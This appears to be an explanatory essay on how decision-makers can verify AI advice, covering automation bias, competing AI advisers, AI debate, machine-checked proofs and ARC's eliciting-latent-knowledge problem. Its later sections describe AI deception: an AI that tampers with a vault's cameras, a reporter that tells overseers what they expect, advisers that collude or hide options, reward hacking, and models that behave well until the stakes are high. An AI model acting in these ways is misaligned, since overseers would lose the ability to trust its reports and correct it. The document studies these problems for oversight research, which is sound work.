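A reader who spends more time on one part of a scan usually has less for the rest. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), Gommers, Verboom and colleagues tracked the eyes of 12 radiologists as they read 150 mammograms. Each reading took about 30 seconds, with or without AI. With AI, the radiologists looked at the cancerous area for 5.4 seconds instead of 4.4, and their eyes covered 9.5% of the breast instead of 11.1%. Their overall accuracy improved, but the change in where they looked could make them more likely to miss a cancer the AI fails to mark. In Taib's study, readers moved their gaze from point to point slightly less often on the cancers the AI had missed.

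Economists treat this as a budgeting problem. Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, model someone who hears an AI's advice and then decides how much further evidence to gather, at a cost in effort. The AI has no goal of its own. In their example, a doctor decides whether to treat a patient who has one of three conditions:

- A mild condition (30% of patients), in which treatment is worth 1.
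- A condition that treatment makes worse (60%), in which it is worth −3.
- A severe condition (10%), in which it is worth 3.

Without AI, the doctor orders some tests, and her decisions bring an average benefit of 0.364 per patient. Now suppose an AI identifies every severe case perfectly. She treats those patients at once, for an average benefit of 0.1 × 3 = 0.300 across all patients. Each remaining patient has a one-third chance of having the mild condition, so even perfect testing would gain at most 0.33 for each of them. In the model, that gain is too small to justify the effort of testing, so she treats none of them. The average benefit falls about 18%, from 0.364 to 0.300, even though the AI was never wrong and the doctor behaved rationally. She is better off when her saved effort is counted, but patients with the mild condition no longer get treated.

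Chen and colleagues prove that this can't happen when there are only two possible states of the world. With more states, good advice about one question can stop a person from investigating another. It can also divert her attention, as in a second example, where a triage worker who is advised that a case is probably routine shifts effort from telling apart three urgent categories to recognising routine cases. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend that audits record follow-up tests, searches and reviews of records, as well as final decisions. A hospital that counted only correct diagnoses might not learn that its doctors had stopped ordering a useful test.

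An AI can also direct attention by choosing what to show. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making* (Guo and Spiess, 2026) studies an algorithm that picks a few facts from a long file and shows them unaltered. Guo and Spiess distinguish naive readers, who take each fact at face value and fill in the rest with their best guess, from sophisticated readers, who also consider why the algorithm chose those facts. If the algorithm always highlights surprises, for example, a sophisticated reader can infer that everything else is fairly ordinary. A selection rule designed for sophisticated readers can serve naive ones extremely badly, so Guo and Spiess recommend designing for the naive reader.

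In a simulation with data on about 1,500 American homes, highlighting up to ten features chosen to suit each home cut the reader's loss by more than half compared with always showing the same ones. It also did better than showing all 43, because a naive reader can draw wrong conclusions from extra facts. But the model assumes that the algorithm's designer wants what the reader wants. Guo and Spiess acknowledge that a designer with other aims could deceive the reader by leaving out the most relevant facts, such as the flooding letters.

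### Who chooses where the decider looks?

Suppose the official can open all ten thousand letters but has time for only a few. If 1% of them contradict the AI's summary, each letter she picks at random has a 99% chance of not being one of those. The probability that a sample of n letters contains at least one is therefore

1 − 0.99ⁿ.

For 50 letters this is about 39%, and for 300 it is about 95%. If the AI picks the 300 letters, she may find none, because the AI can choose from the 9,900 letters that agree with the summary. This can happen even if the AI doesn't intend it, because a system that misfiled the contradictory letters will probably also leave them out when she asks for typical examples.

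A random sample also protects her against an adviser that knows she will check, as long as it can't predict which letters she will draw. But she has to read them well. If she recognises a contradiction only 60% of the time, a sample of 300 has an 84% chance of exposing the problem, and she needs about 500 letters to get back to 95%.

Random checks usually miss rare evidence. If one engineer among the ten thousand correspondents has noticed that the bridge design is unsafe, a sample of 300 will contain that letter only 3% of the time. She needs a targeted search or a direct invitation to people with relevant expertise to find it.

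### Time, expertise and navigation

Lack of time is the simplest limit on raw-data access. Reading ten thousand letters at one minute each would take about 167 hours, while reading 300 would take five. A ministry can therefore give the official an afternoon to read a random sample, even if it can't give her a month to read them all. Sampling suits a summary of many records better than a series of separate decisions, because checking one patient's scan doesn't help the next patient. A hospital that wants doctors to examine every scan has to limit how many each of them reads.

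Extra time won't help someone who can't interpret the data. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study in which nearly 800 people, from laypeople to primary care physicians, used an AI that explained its diagnoses of skin conditions. The explanations improved laypeople's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and reduced it by about 21% when it was wrong. Physicians did not follow this pattern. The remedy is to give the raw data to someone trained to read it, and to test that person without the AI on cases with known answers, since long use of AI may weaken the skill. Dratsch's results suggest that expertise reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it, and some questions may be beyond any human expert.

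The third limit is that people may depend on the AI to find the relevant data. In an ICO case study, a recruiting manager can read every candidate's answers and has been trained to review them all. But the AI tool also scores each candidate green, amber or red, and the manager reads the green candidates' answers and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The employer could hide the colours until the manager had read a random selection of answers. In the ministry, the official could use an ordinary text search that the AI doesn't control. Searching for "flood" would find many of the sixty warnings, though not one that says "the underpass fills up every January", and she would have to think of flooding first. She could also read a random sample, which doesn't require her to guess the topic. A sample of 300 letters would include at least one of the sixty warnings about 84% of the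 time. Both methods depend on a complete archive, so the ministry should number and store every letter before the AI system receives it.

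## Several AI advisers with different interests

A random sample of 300 of the ten thousand letters would almost certainly miss the one from the engineer who thinks the bridge design is unsafe. The main argument for a separate adviser is that one opposed to the road would have a reason to search all the letters for this warning and quote it to the official. She would then not have to think of the danger herself.

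### A defence lawyer joins the prosecutor

When the prosecutor alone designed the investigation, the judge convicted 60 of every 100 defendants, and half of those 60 were innocent. *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2016) adds a defence lawyer who gains from every acquittal. Both lawyers choose their investigations at the same time, and the judge sees both results. In the only equilibrium, where neither lawyer would change their choice given the other's, the judge learns the whole truth and decides every case correctly.

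To see why, take the 60 defendants whom the prosecutor's investigation leaves at a 50% probability of guilt.

1. The defence lawyer orders a test that proves one guilty defendant's guilt. Only 29 of the other 59 are now guilty, which is just under half, so the judge acquits all 59.
2. The prosecutor orders a test that clears one innocent defendant. Exactly half of the remaining 58 are guilty, so the judge convicts them all.
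3. The defence lawyer proves the guilt of one more defendant, and the judge acquits the other 57.

As long as the judge is unsure about anyone, one of the lawyers gains from another test. The other lawyer can't undo it, because he can add evidence but not remove it. Leaving out something like the flooding letters would be just as hard to sustain if a second adviser opposed the road and could open the letters.

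The result requires that investigations cost nothing, that each lawyer can run any test he likes, and that neither starts with private knowledge. The judge must know which tests they ran and be able to verify what they report. One lawyer's gain must be the other's loss. For any two possible states of the world, at least one lawyer must also care how sure the judge is about which is true, because a fact that matters to neither lawyer can stay hidden.

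A second prosecutor might change nothing. Complete disclosure would be an equilibrium, since neither prosecutor could hide what the other revealed. But the original investigation, with its 60 convictions, would also be an equilibrium, and both prosecutors prefer it.

Even opponents can share an interest in secrecy. Gentzkow and Kamenica imagine the trial of a confessed terrorist, where the only open question is whether the CIA obtained the confession legally or through torture. The lawyers want different verdicts, but both want to keep terrorist groups from learning the CIA's methods. If they could collude, they would reveal nothing. Competition makes them reveal some information, but not necessarily all of it. When the weight on secrecy is 16, in a range of 4 to 25, the formulas allow an outcome in which the judge is never more than 75% sure and is wrong a quarter of the time.

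More advisers can make the decider worse off. Suppose two advisers would each gladly report an important fact on its own, but strongly dislike revealing it together with a trivial one. If each expects the other to report the trivial fact, neither will add the important one. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating* also identifies cases where more advisers or better outside information hurt the decider.

Governments have set up separate advisers too. The US Congress has the final say on the federal budget, but until the 1970s it relied heavily on the president's budget office for figures. Congress created its own Congressional Budget Office in 1974, during a dispute over President Nixon's refusal to spend money that Congress had approved. Congressional leaders appoint the director, and the office employs its own economists. In 1994 it estimated that President Clinton's health plan would add more than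 $70 billion to the deficit over six years, while the administration had predicted a saving of nearly $60 billion. The office's analysis is more independent than its data, much of which still comes from government agencies.

### Advisers who are each misaligned

Few advisers have exactly opposite interests. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, study a user who consults several AI systems, none of which shares her goals. In one of their examples, a doctor consults medical models that each favour a particular company's drug. Suppose two such models have different sponsors, and each scores a drug by its benefit to the patient, plus a bonus of 0.2 for its sponsor's drug. For either sponsor's drug, the average of the two scores is the benefit to the patient plus 0.1, so the average ranks the two drugs as the doctor would.

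The theory requires the user's goals to lie close to some weighted mixture of the advisers' goals. The set of all such mixtures is called the convex hull of the advisers' goals. With two goals and two advisers, it is a line segment. In the drawing below, the goals are a road's safety and its low cost, and each person's weights on them add up to 1. A and B are the advisers, and X is an official who cares equally about both goals.

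```
Weight on safety   0    0.1       0.3       0.5       0.7       0.9  1
Condition holds          B-------------------X-------------------A
Condition fails                              X         B---------A
```

In the upper case, an equal mixture of A and B matches the official's goals. In the lower case, every mixture gives safety a weight of at least 0.7, so both advisers might play down evidence that a safer design isn't worth its price.

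Collina and colleagues prove that if the condition holds exactly, the user does as well in every equilibrium as she would with a perfectly aligned adviser. The argument is short:

1. Suppose the advisers have settled on ways of answering that leave her worse off than that.
2. Any one of them could switch to telling her everything she needs to make the best choice. She would then act the same way whichever adviser switched.
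3. The switch would benefit her. Because her goals are a mixture of the advisers' goals, it would also benefit at least one adviser.
4. That adviser would switch, so they had not really settled.

If the best mixture differs from her goals by at most ε, she loses at most 2ε. Such a gap arises in the doctor's case if physiotherapy is also an option. The models compete over which drug she prescribes, but both gain if she prescribes one. Neither gets a bonus for recommending physiotherapy, so their average favours either drug over it by 0.1. Allowing for a constant shift, ε is 0.05, and the doctor could lose up to 0.1.

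The advisers must also take each other into account. Collina and colleagues describe a prosecutor and a defence lawyer who each design an investigation as if the other did not exist. Two-thirds of the defendants are guilty, so without evidence the judge would convict everyone, and the prosecutor therefore reveals nothing. The defence lawyer's report points to innocence for every innocent defendant and half of the guilty ones. The judge acquits everyone in both groups and is right two-thirds of the time, as she would be with no evidence, even though her goals are an exact mixture of the lawyers'. Two AI tools with opposite biases may therefore help very little if their developers never considered that an official might use both.

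It is also unclear whether real advisers would reach an equilibrium. Yachbes and Tardos cite a proof by Hossain and colleagues that even finding one adviser's best response to the others can be computationally intractable. In the model, all the advisers see the same facts. If the ministry lost the flooding letters before any AI read them, competition among the advisers would not reveal what the letters said.

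It may be easier for the user to test all the advisers, pick the one that serves her best and then listen only to it. The same 2ε bound then holds with fewer assumptions. Each adviser cares what she does even if she rejects it, so each has a reason to offer her something better than a rival with different aims would. *Reaping the Informational Surplus in Bayesian Persuasion* (2020) similarly finds that competing advisers reveal everything when the user will hear only one of them, though they may hold something back when she hears them all.

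Collina and colleagues tested the mixture condition by asking a language model to judge 1,000 ethical scenarios under 100 rewordings of one prompt. The best weighted mixture of the 100 versions matched the original prompt's judgments with about 52% less error than the best single version. When the target was average human film ratings, the reduction was 71% to 75%, depending on the method. A simple average did badly, and for films it was worse than the best single version. The theorem only requires that the right weights exist, so the user doesn't need to know them.

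They also simulated the procurement version, with up to six advisers and payoffs taken from small tables. The user's payoff never fell below the guaranteed level, though it sometimes only just reached it. Adding a second adviser usually brought a significant gain. The simulations computed each adviser's best choice, so they don't show that deployed language models would compete this way.

### A second opinion that the first adviser can predict

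An official might ask a chatbot to check a consultant's advice. Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, model an adviser who knows this might happen. The adviser can predict the chatbot's answer, perhaps by asking it the same question, but doesn't know whether the official will consult it.

Suppose the official has to set a drainage budget. Her first guess, €10 million, is correct, and the chatbot would also recommend €10 million. The consultant wants her to spend €16 million. She gives equal weight to her own guess and to each recommendation she hears. The model's formulas give the following results.

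| How often she asks the chatbot | Consultant recommends | Budget if she doesn't ask | Budget if she asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | €22m | €16m | |
| Half the time | €23.8m | €16.9m | €14.6m |
| Always | €28m | | €16m |

If the consultant didn't expect her to ask the chatbot, it would recommend €22 million, and her asking would bring the budget down to €14 million. If the consultant knows that she always asks, it exaggerates enough to get the full €16 million, so she gains nothing from the second opinion. If she asks half the time, she saves about €0.2 million on average. The consultant loses a little because no single recommendation suits it both when she asks and when she doesn't.

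This official is fairly naive, because she never wonders why the consultant's figure has risen to €28 million. The same tactic can help the person deciding. If €16 million were the right budget, the consultant's exaggeration would offset the chatbot's mistake. In a forecasting game that Liu and Sinchaisri ran with 69 people, the main adviser's recommendation offset the personal AI's error in this way, and the participants' average error fell.

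An adviser whose target differs from the AI's answer does worse when it can only partly predict that answer. A consultant would therefore find it harder to neutralise a second opinion based on a site visit or a private conversation with residents than one from a chatbot the consultant can also use.

### AI debate before a weaker judge

The judge in the courtroom model understands every test result, but a real official who receives two conflicting expert reports may not know which to believe. In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to supervise AI systems that know more than the people judging them. Two AIs argue for opposite answers, and a person picks the winner. The researchers hoped that refuting a lie would be easier than defending one.

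Experiments with AI debate in 2024 gave mixed results. Khan and colleagues had language models debate questions about a story that the judge couldn't read. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without one. For AI judges, the figures were 76% and 48%. Kenton and colleagues tested AI judges on a wider range of tasks, including mathematics, coding and logic. When the judge had access to the same information as the debaters, judges were not consistently more accurate with a debate than when answering alone.

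*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) suggests that some of the gains in hidden-story experiments come from debaters finding evidence, not from judges getting better at checking it. That would still help the transport official, who hasn't read the ten thousand letters, but it would be less useful to a doctor who can already see the whole scan. The paper also describes a 2025 study in which Engels and colleagues compared four oversight games. Debate did best for a given gap in ability between the AI and its overseer, but every method succeeded less often as the AI grew stronger.

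In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments. They arranged for about half to start with a false general belief about their topic. Then either two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite answers to a more specific question, or one copy argued for a single answer, which was right half the time. The researchers also ran debates with AI judges.

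| Judge | Advice | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | One AI adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| People | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Groups of people | Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | Debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The changes for people with one adviser and for Claude Sonnet 4 could be due to chance. Debate helped the human judges, but their 57.6% accuracy is still a poor basis for an important decision, since guessing would have made them right half the time. People who were more confident after a debate were more often right, which may explain why weighted voting did well. Discussing the debate in a group did not improve accuracy further.

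The single adviser in this experiment often had to defend a false answer, which makes the comparison weak. Elasky and colleagues used a fairer design. One AI proposed its own solution to a coding problem or logic puzzle, and a critic could agree or disagree. In three of five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge, adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points, on a measure that weights recognising right and wrong solutions equally. The judges also accepted fewer wrong solutions. In the other two pairings, the critic made no difference.

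For a pairing to succeed, the critic had to be better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions, and the judge had to check what the critic said. In the failed pairings, judges checked the solution much less often after a critic had spoken, and merely noted its objection. An official could make the same mistake by noting a critic's claim of flooding without opening the letters it cites. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so a ministry might get most of the benefit from one short critique.

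Having advisers oppose each other may not be the best arrangement. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two AI advisers tried to resolve their disagreement together while a weaker AI judged. Their collaboration beat debate in 10 of 12 conditions. Cooperation makes sense when both advisers are trying to find the right answer, but two sponsored medical models might cooperate by agreeing to prescribe a drug.

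Developers can also use debate in training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), one AI solves a problem, another criticises the solution, and the first replies before a judge decides. Carro and colleagues call their results the first evidence that models trained through debate exploit flaws in their grading less than models given standard training with AI feedback. They also cite work by Wells and colleagues in which debaters learned to exploit the judge.

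### Errors with a common cause

Two advisers can have opposite interests and still make the same mistake. If each answers 10% of yes-or-no questions incorrectly and their errors are independent, both are wrong 1% of the time (10% × 10%). If half of each adviser's errors instead come from a shared cause, that cause alone makes both wrong 5% of the time, and their unrelated errors occasionally coincide too.

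| Share of errors with a common cause | Both wrong | They disagree | Wrong when they agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 18% | 1.2% |
| Half | 5.3% | 9.5% | 5.8% |
| All | 10% | 0% | 10% |

Adding more advisers would not solve this. If five advisers were each wrong 10% of the time and their errors were independent, they would all be wrong on only one question in 100,000, but if all five had half their errors in common, they would all be wrong at least 5% of the time.

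A ministry could test whether two advisers make independent errors by asking both of them questions with known answers and counting how often they disagree. If each is wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, they should disagree on about 18% of the questions. If they disagree on only 9%, their agreement on a real case deserves much less trust.

AI advisers can share many causes of error. Developers train different models on much of the same text, and two companies may sell products built on the same underlying model. Two advisers may also read the same faulty record, as happened with the target list and the no-strike list for Minab. Buying from a second vendor removes only some of these causes. A residents' group with its own photographs of the flooded junction has information that neither AI could get from the ministry's files.

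Carro and colleagues provide some evidence that variety helps, although they varied the judges and not the advisers. Panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 became slightly less accurate after discussing a debate, falling from 50.9% to 48.1%, which could be chance. Panels of different models, which also had different personas, rose from 58.3% to 64.3%. On panels of copies, correct judges in the minority switched to the majority's answer more often than incorrect ones did. The reverse was true on mixed panels of seven.

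Independence also matters for the convex hull result. Collina and colleagues calculate how many advisers would be enough if each adviser's goals were set in an independent attempt to match the user's, with errors that cancel out on average. For a decision with two options and two possible states of the world, their formula gives 254 advisers for a 95% chance that ε is at most 0.1. Far fewer may be enough in practice, but if every vendor's training pushes advisers' goals in the same direction, even an unlimited number of advisers would share that bias.

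### Collusion and the choice of the second adviser

Advisers with completely opposed interests have nothing to gain from colluding, because whatever helps one hurts the other. The two medical models could both benefit from keeping physiotherapy out of the doctor's view, since each has an interest in selling drugs. If they ran on copies of the same language model, they might both leave it out without communicating. A hospital could add a third adviser with no interest in selling drugs, which would also bring the doctor's goals closer to a mixture of the advisers'. It could also stop the advisers from exchanging messages and reward each one for proving an omission in another's report. This would make them more like the two lawyers, but it might also encourage trivial objections.

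Whoever picks the second adviser can undermine all of this. A prosecutor who could choose the defence lawyer would choose a bad one, and a vendor that supplies both the ministry's summary tool and its critic has a similar incentive to supply a weak critic. The vendor could also predict what the critic will say and adjust the summary in advance, like the consultant in the drainage example. An official who already favours the road may pick a critic that rarely objects.

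Congress avoided this problem by appointing the head of its own budget office. The ministry could let the people who would lose most from the road choose the critic, since they have the strongest reason to find a good one. They may oppose every road, but the official can allow for a known bias and read any letter they cite. She could first test the critic on invented consultations with planted warnings, although this works only for questions whose answers somebody already knows.

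## Checking advice beyond human expertise: a machine-checked proof and a guarded vault

Some advice concerns questions that no human could answer alone. Suppose a foreign minister must decide whether to sign a treaty that limits her country and a rival to 200 long-range missiles each. Her AI adviser has analysed millions of messages, satellite photographs and trade records. It recommends signing, because it expects the rival to comply and inspectors to catch any cheating. No human can follow the whole analysis. The minister could ask another AI to check it, but then she would need to know whether that AI is reliable.

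### The verification regress

Set out in steps, the problem is:

1. The minister can't tell whether the advice is right by examining it.
2. She can't tell by examining the adviser either.
3. So she needs a second source to confirm the advice.
4. She can rely on that source only if she knows it is reliable on questions of this kind.
5. She can't learn this by examining the source.
6. She can't learn it from events, because the answers to such questions never emerge or emerge too late.
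7. So she needs a third source to vouch for the second, and the same conditions apply to it.

No matter how many checkers she adds, she has no reason to trust any of them. Their agreement doesn't help much if they might all be making the same mistake.

Patients sensibly rely on doctors they can't judge, because licensing boards and decades of results support that trust. The example therefore counts against step 6 rather than step 4. Each of the following ways out of the regress also requires denying a particular step.

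| Way out | Step it denies |
|---|---|
| Advice that is easier to check than to produce | 1 |
| Reading the adviser's internal activity | 2 |
| A checker simple enough for people to inspect | 5 |
| Track records, and predictions that events soon test | 6 |

### A proof that nobody has to take on trust

Relying on an AI's word is easiest to avoid in mathematics. The Navier–Stokes equations, which are about 200 years old, describe how fluids move, but nobody knew whether they always give finite answers. A "blowup" would be a point where the predicted speed becomes infinite, as if water circling a drain spun faster without limit. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that about 10,000 AI agents had proved in 88 hours that blowups can happen. The agents sent 2.7 million messages, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* Mathematicians don't need to read these messages to trust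 the result, because OpenAI also produced a version of the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

A very short proof shows how this works. To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even:

1. Call the numbers 2a and 2b, by the definition of "even".
2. Their sum is 2a + 2b.
3. This equals 2(a + b), by the distributive law.
4. So the sum is even, by the definition again.

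In Lean, every step must follow from a definition, an axiom or an earlier result by a fixed rule. A small program called the kernel checks each step. If the third line said 2(a + b + 1), the kernel would reject the proof, whoever wrote it. An AI can therefore find a proof by any method, and even a dishonest AI can't get a false step past a correctly working kernel.

The kernel is a second source, but people can examine its several thousand lines of code and compare it with independent versions that programmers have written. A harder theorem takes longer to check but doesn't require a more sophisticated kernel, so people who have tested the kernel on easy proofs can rely on it for proofs they could never follow. The software or the computer could still have a bug, but Scientific American reports that Lean certification "all but guarantees" that a proof is correct.

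Until recently, translating a proof into such a language took too much work. In *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, Cook (2026) recalls a 2005 estimate of 40 hours for each page of an undergraduate textbook. If a page of research takes 20 times as long, as he supposes, OpenAI's 166-page paper would take 132,800 hours. OpenAI translated it in 17 hours. An hour of a large AI system's work isn't comparable to an hour of a person's, but the change makes formal checking practical for problems where nobody would have paid for it before.

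Other people also need to be able to run the check. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic published Lean files alongside their own results on related equations, and The Next Web points out that this lets others check the proofs by machine. If a company announced that Lean had accepted a secret file, outsiders would have to trust the company.

### What people must still judge

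Lean checks the statement as typed, which may differ from what its author meant. A theorem about blowups needs formal definitions of a fluid, a smooth force and an infinite speed. If the definitions accidentally allowed an infinite force, the theorem could be true but worthless. An expert therefore has to read the statement and its definitions and check that the author hasn't added a convenient axiom, which is much less work than reading the proof.

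The theorem may also answer a different question from the one people care about. OpenAI's proof allows a smooth outside force to push the fluid. The official prize problem permits this, but the proof leaves open whether a fluid can blow up without a push. Alpöge and Buckmaster proved in November, with heavy AI assistance, that it can. Checking the proof in Lean also could not settle the dispute over whether OpenAI had benefited from Alpöge and Buckmaster's unpublished work. OpenAI denied that its staff or agents had seen the work, but could not rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models.

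People can also know that a theorem is true without understanding why. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranks three AI-assisted results by how fully mathematicians have "digested" them. The first, about a simpler set of fluid equations, has a readable proof. The November proof about Navier–Stokes has a clear strategy but still needs a proper write-up. In the third, Alpöge used an internal AI model to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, a statement with deep consequences for prime numbers. That proof is enormous and exists only in Lean, so working out its strategy will take time.

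Formal proof could help the minister with part of the treaty. Cook notes that people can also formally verify that security policies achieve their purpose, given certain assumptions. Suppose the rival declares 100 storage sites, and inspectors visit 20 of them at random each year. If it hides extra missiles at five of these sites, the probability that inspectors visit at least one of the five is

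1 − (80 × 79 × 78 × 77 × 76) / (100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96) = 0.68.

The minister can trust this calculation whatever she thinks of the AI that supplied it. But it assumes that the missiles are at declared sites. If the rival keeps them in a secret tunnel, the inspectors have no chance of finding them, even though the calculation is correct. A formal proof would make this assumption explicit, so her staff could argue about it, but they couldn't learn from it whether the tunnel exists.

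### The diamond and the cameras

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes a case where the regress is much harder to stop. An AI protects a diamond in a vault by operating machinery too complicated for the owner to follow. It predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible sequence of actions. People judge which predicted videos look good, and the AI learns to choose actions that lead to such videos. It therefore searches for actions that make the diamond look safe, whether or not they keep it safe.

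Suppose the best real defence keeps the diamond in view 95% of the time, while a photograph taped in front of the camera shows a diamond 99% of the time. The AI would choose the photograph. The owner could put a scale under the diamond, but the AI might then replace the diamond with a glass copy of the same weight, which passes both tests 97% of the time. A third sensor might detect the glass, until a more capable AI found a way to fool all three. More sensors make deception harder, but the AI is still searching for whatever actions produce the best sensor readings. Christiano and colleagues favour installing many independent sensors but object to relying on them, partly because it seems dangerous to need more and more sensors to protect the diamond from the owner's own AI.

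The AI's record of accurate predictions doesn't help either, because its prediction that the camera will show a diamond comes true whether or not the diamond is there.

But to predict the picture correctly after tampering, the AI must in some sense take the tampering into account. Christiano and colleagues call this its latent knowledge. They ask how to train a "reporter", an added part of the AI that uses the same internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People can supply correct training answers only for cases they understand, and at least two kinds of reporter would give those answers. A "direct translator" answers from the AI's latent knowledge, while a "human simulator" gives the answer a person would reach from watching the video.

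| What happens | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|
| The robber fails | Yes | Yes |
| The robber visibly takes the diamond | No | No |
| The robber leaves a copy that no person could detect | No | Yes |

The direct translator and the human simulator differ only in the last case, where people can't provide a reliable training answer. If people make mistakes, training favours the human simulator. With ten wrong labels among 1,000, an accurate direct translator would match 990 labels and a perfect human simulator would match all 1,000.

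### Attempts to train an honest reporter

Christiano and colleagues look for training methods that would work even in the worst case. One person proposes a method, and another tries to describe a situation in which it would produce a dishonest reporter.

One proposal is to have a person tamper with the vault in ways that other people would miss, then label the results truthfully. A reporter that copied an ordinary observer would fail this training. But a reporter could pass by considering every trick a human might think of, and it would still miss an attack based on a fact about transistors that no human knows.

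AI assistants could teach people more science, so that they recognise such attacks. But even if methods like debate made these assistants honest, the vault's AI might always have information that people and their assistants lack, because training an AI to predict something may take much less computation than training one to explain it. For example, training an AI to predict how proteins fold might take far less computation than training one that can explain each fold.

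A third idea is to search for the changes to human beliefs that would produce the best predictions. But the most accurate model of the vault might have no concept of a diamond, and people who adopted it could no longer answer their original question.

These counterexamples don't show that a real AI would become a human simulator. ARC acknowledged in *Prizes for ELK proposals* that such situations might not come up in practice. But an owner who can test the reporter only on cases she understands can't tell whether it is a human simulator.

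The 2021 report expressed hope for significant progress within a year, but researchers were still working on the problem in 2026. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), suggested examining how a prediction arises, since the predicted picture is the same whether the diamond stays or someone fools the camera, but for different reasons. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) lists this approach as an optional part of a broader plan. ARC hopes to work out from a model's structure how often it would behave catastrophically, without having to observe a catastrophe. One of its best results so far concerns simple networks with random weights, and ARC still needs ways to handle trained models and real-world inputs.

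Another approach, described in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), is to train a language model with several levels of oversight in the hope that it will later answer as if an ideal evaluator were judging it. People can't provide that ideal oversight during training, so they would have to trust the model to generalise to it.

Automated AI researchers may not solve the problem quickly either. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) found that AI agents were better than 28 experienced human researchers at reducing failures such as deception and sycophancy. But they chose failures that public benchmarks can measure, and contrasted these with hard-to-supervise tasks such as eliciting latent knowledge.

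The minister faces a similar difficulty if she asks the AI what satellite images will show after she signs. It may correctly predict empty launch pads, which would satisfy her analysts, but the pads would look just as empty if the rival had moved the missiles into a tunnel. The AI may have inferred the tunnel from electricity use and cement deliveries. A direct translator would report the tunnel, while a human simulator would tell her that the rival was complying.

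### Advice that is easier to check than to produce

Sometimes people can check an answer they could not have found. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes a while, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 works. Likewise, the transport official can open a letter that an AI cites, whether or not the AI is honest.

This works better for claims that something exists than for claims that nothing does. If the AI tells the minister that a photograph shows an undeclared missile depot, her analysts can look at the photograph. If it tells her that the rival has no undeclared depots, it can't point to any single piece of evidence that settles the question. The same is true of the treaty's text. A lawyer can quickly confirm that two clauses conflict, but not that the treaty contains no loophole.

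The minister can therefore often check reasons to refuse more easily than reasons to sign. An adviser could exploit this to try to block the treaty by presenting only objections, all of them true. Even if a second AI listed the benefits and her staff verified every claim on both sides, she would still have to weigh the benefits against the objections, and she could not confirm with a short check that she had done so correctly.

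### Track records

An adviser's past answers can show that it is reliable without anyone understanding its reasoning. The minister could ask the AI for 100 forecasts about the rival, such as whether it will attend a summit or test a missile by June, and compare them with what happens. She should record the forecasts before the events, because an AI's answers about old treaties may come from records of how they ended.

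An adviser that is wrong 3% of the time would get all 100 forecasts right about 5% of the time, since 0.97¹⁰⁰ is 0.048. A perfect record is therefore good evidence against an error rate much above 3% on such questions. But the treaty may be a different kind of question, because countries rarely sign major arms treaties and compliance in secret is harder to predict than attendance at a summit.

A good record also can't rule out an adviser that behaves well only until the stakes are high. An AI trying to get the minister to sign a bad treaty would have good reason to get the small forecasts right first. Winer's research is based on never assuming that a system's unseen behaviour resembles its observed behaviour, even after many successes. A minister can't follow such a strict rule, because she then couldn't trust even experienced advisers, but it is a sensible standard for rare and disastrous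 failures.

The regress returns if nobody can observe the outcomes. If the AI has correctly forecast 50 times that inspectors would find no violation, the rival may never have cheated, or it may have cheated without being caught. These forecasts show that the AI can predict inspection reports, much as the vault's AI can predict what the camera will show.

### Predictions about the treaty itself

The minister can also ask what else would happen if the advice were right. Suppose the AI claims that the rival wants to comply because it can't afford more missiles, and predicts that the rival will close two factories before the treaty takes effect. If the closures are 80% likely when the rival means to comply and 20% likely when it means to cheat, seeing the factories close should raise her confidence that it means to comply from 50% to 80%.

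But a rival that meant to cheat might close old factories for show. If a cheating rival were 70% likely to do this, her belief would rise only to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.7), or about 53%. A prediction is useful only if the predicted outcome is less likely when the advice is wrong. She should therefore choose the test together with someone who expects the rival to cheat, rather than leave the choice to the adviser.

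She could also reduce how much she has to believe before signing by splitting the treaty into stages. The two countries could each destroy 20 missiles, let inspectors count the remains and then move on to the next 20. If the adviser was wrong about the first stage, her country would lose little and she could stop. Stages don't protect her from a rival that complies until the last one, or from a secret stockpile. And if she refuses to sign, she will never learn whether the rival would have complied, just as a bank never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid.

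### Reading the adviser's internal activity

Researchers might find information about the tunnel in the activity of an AI's neural network even if the AI doesn't mention it. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward without doing the task as intended. Goodfire's researchers built probes, small detectors that read the network's activity, to catch reward hacking as it happens.

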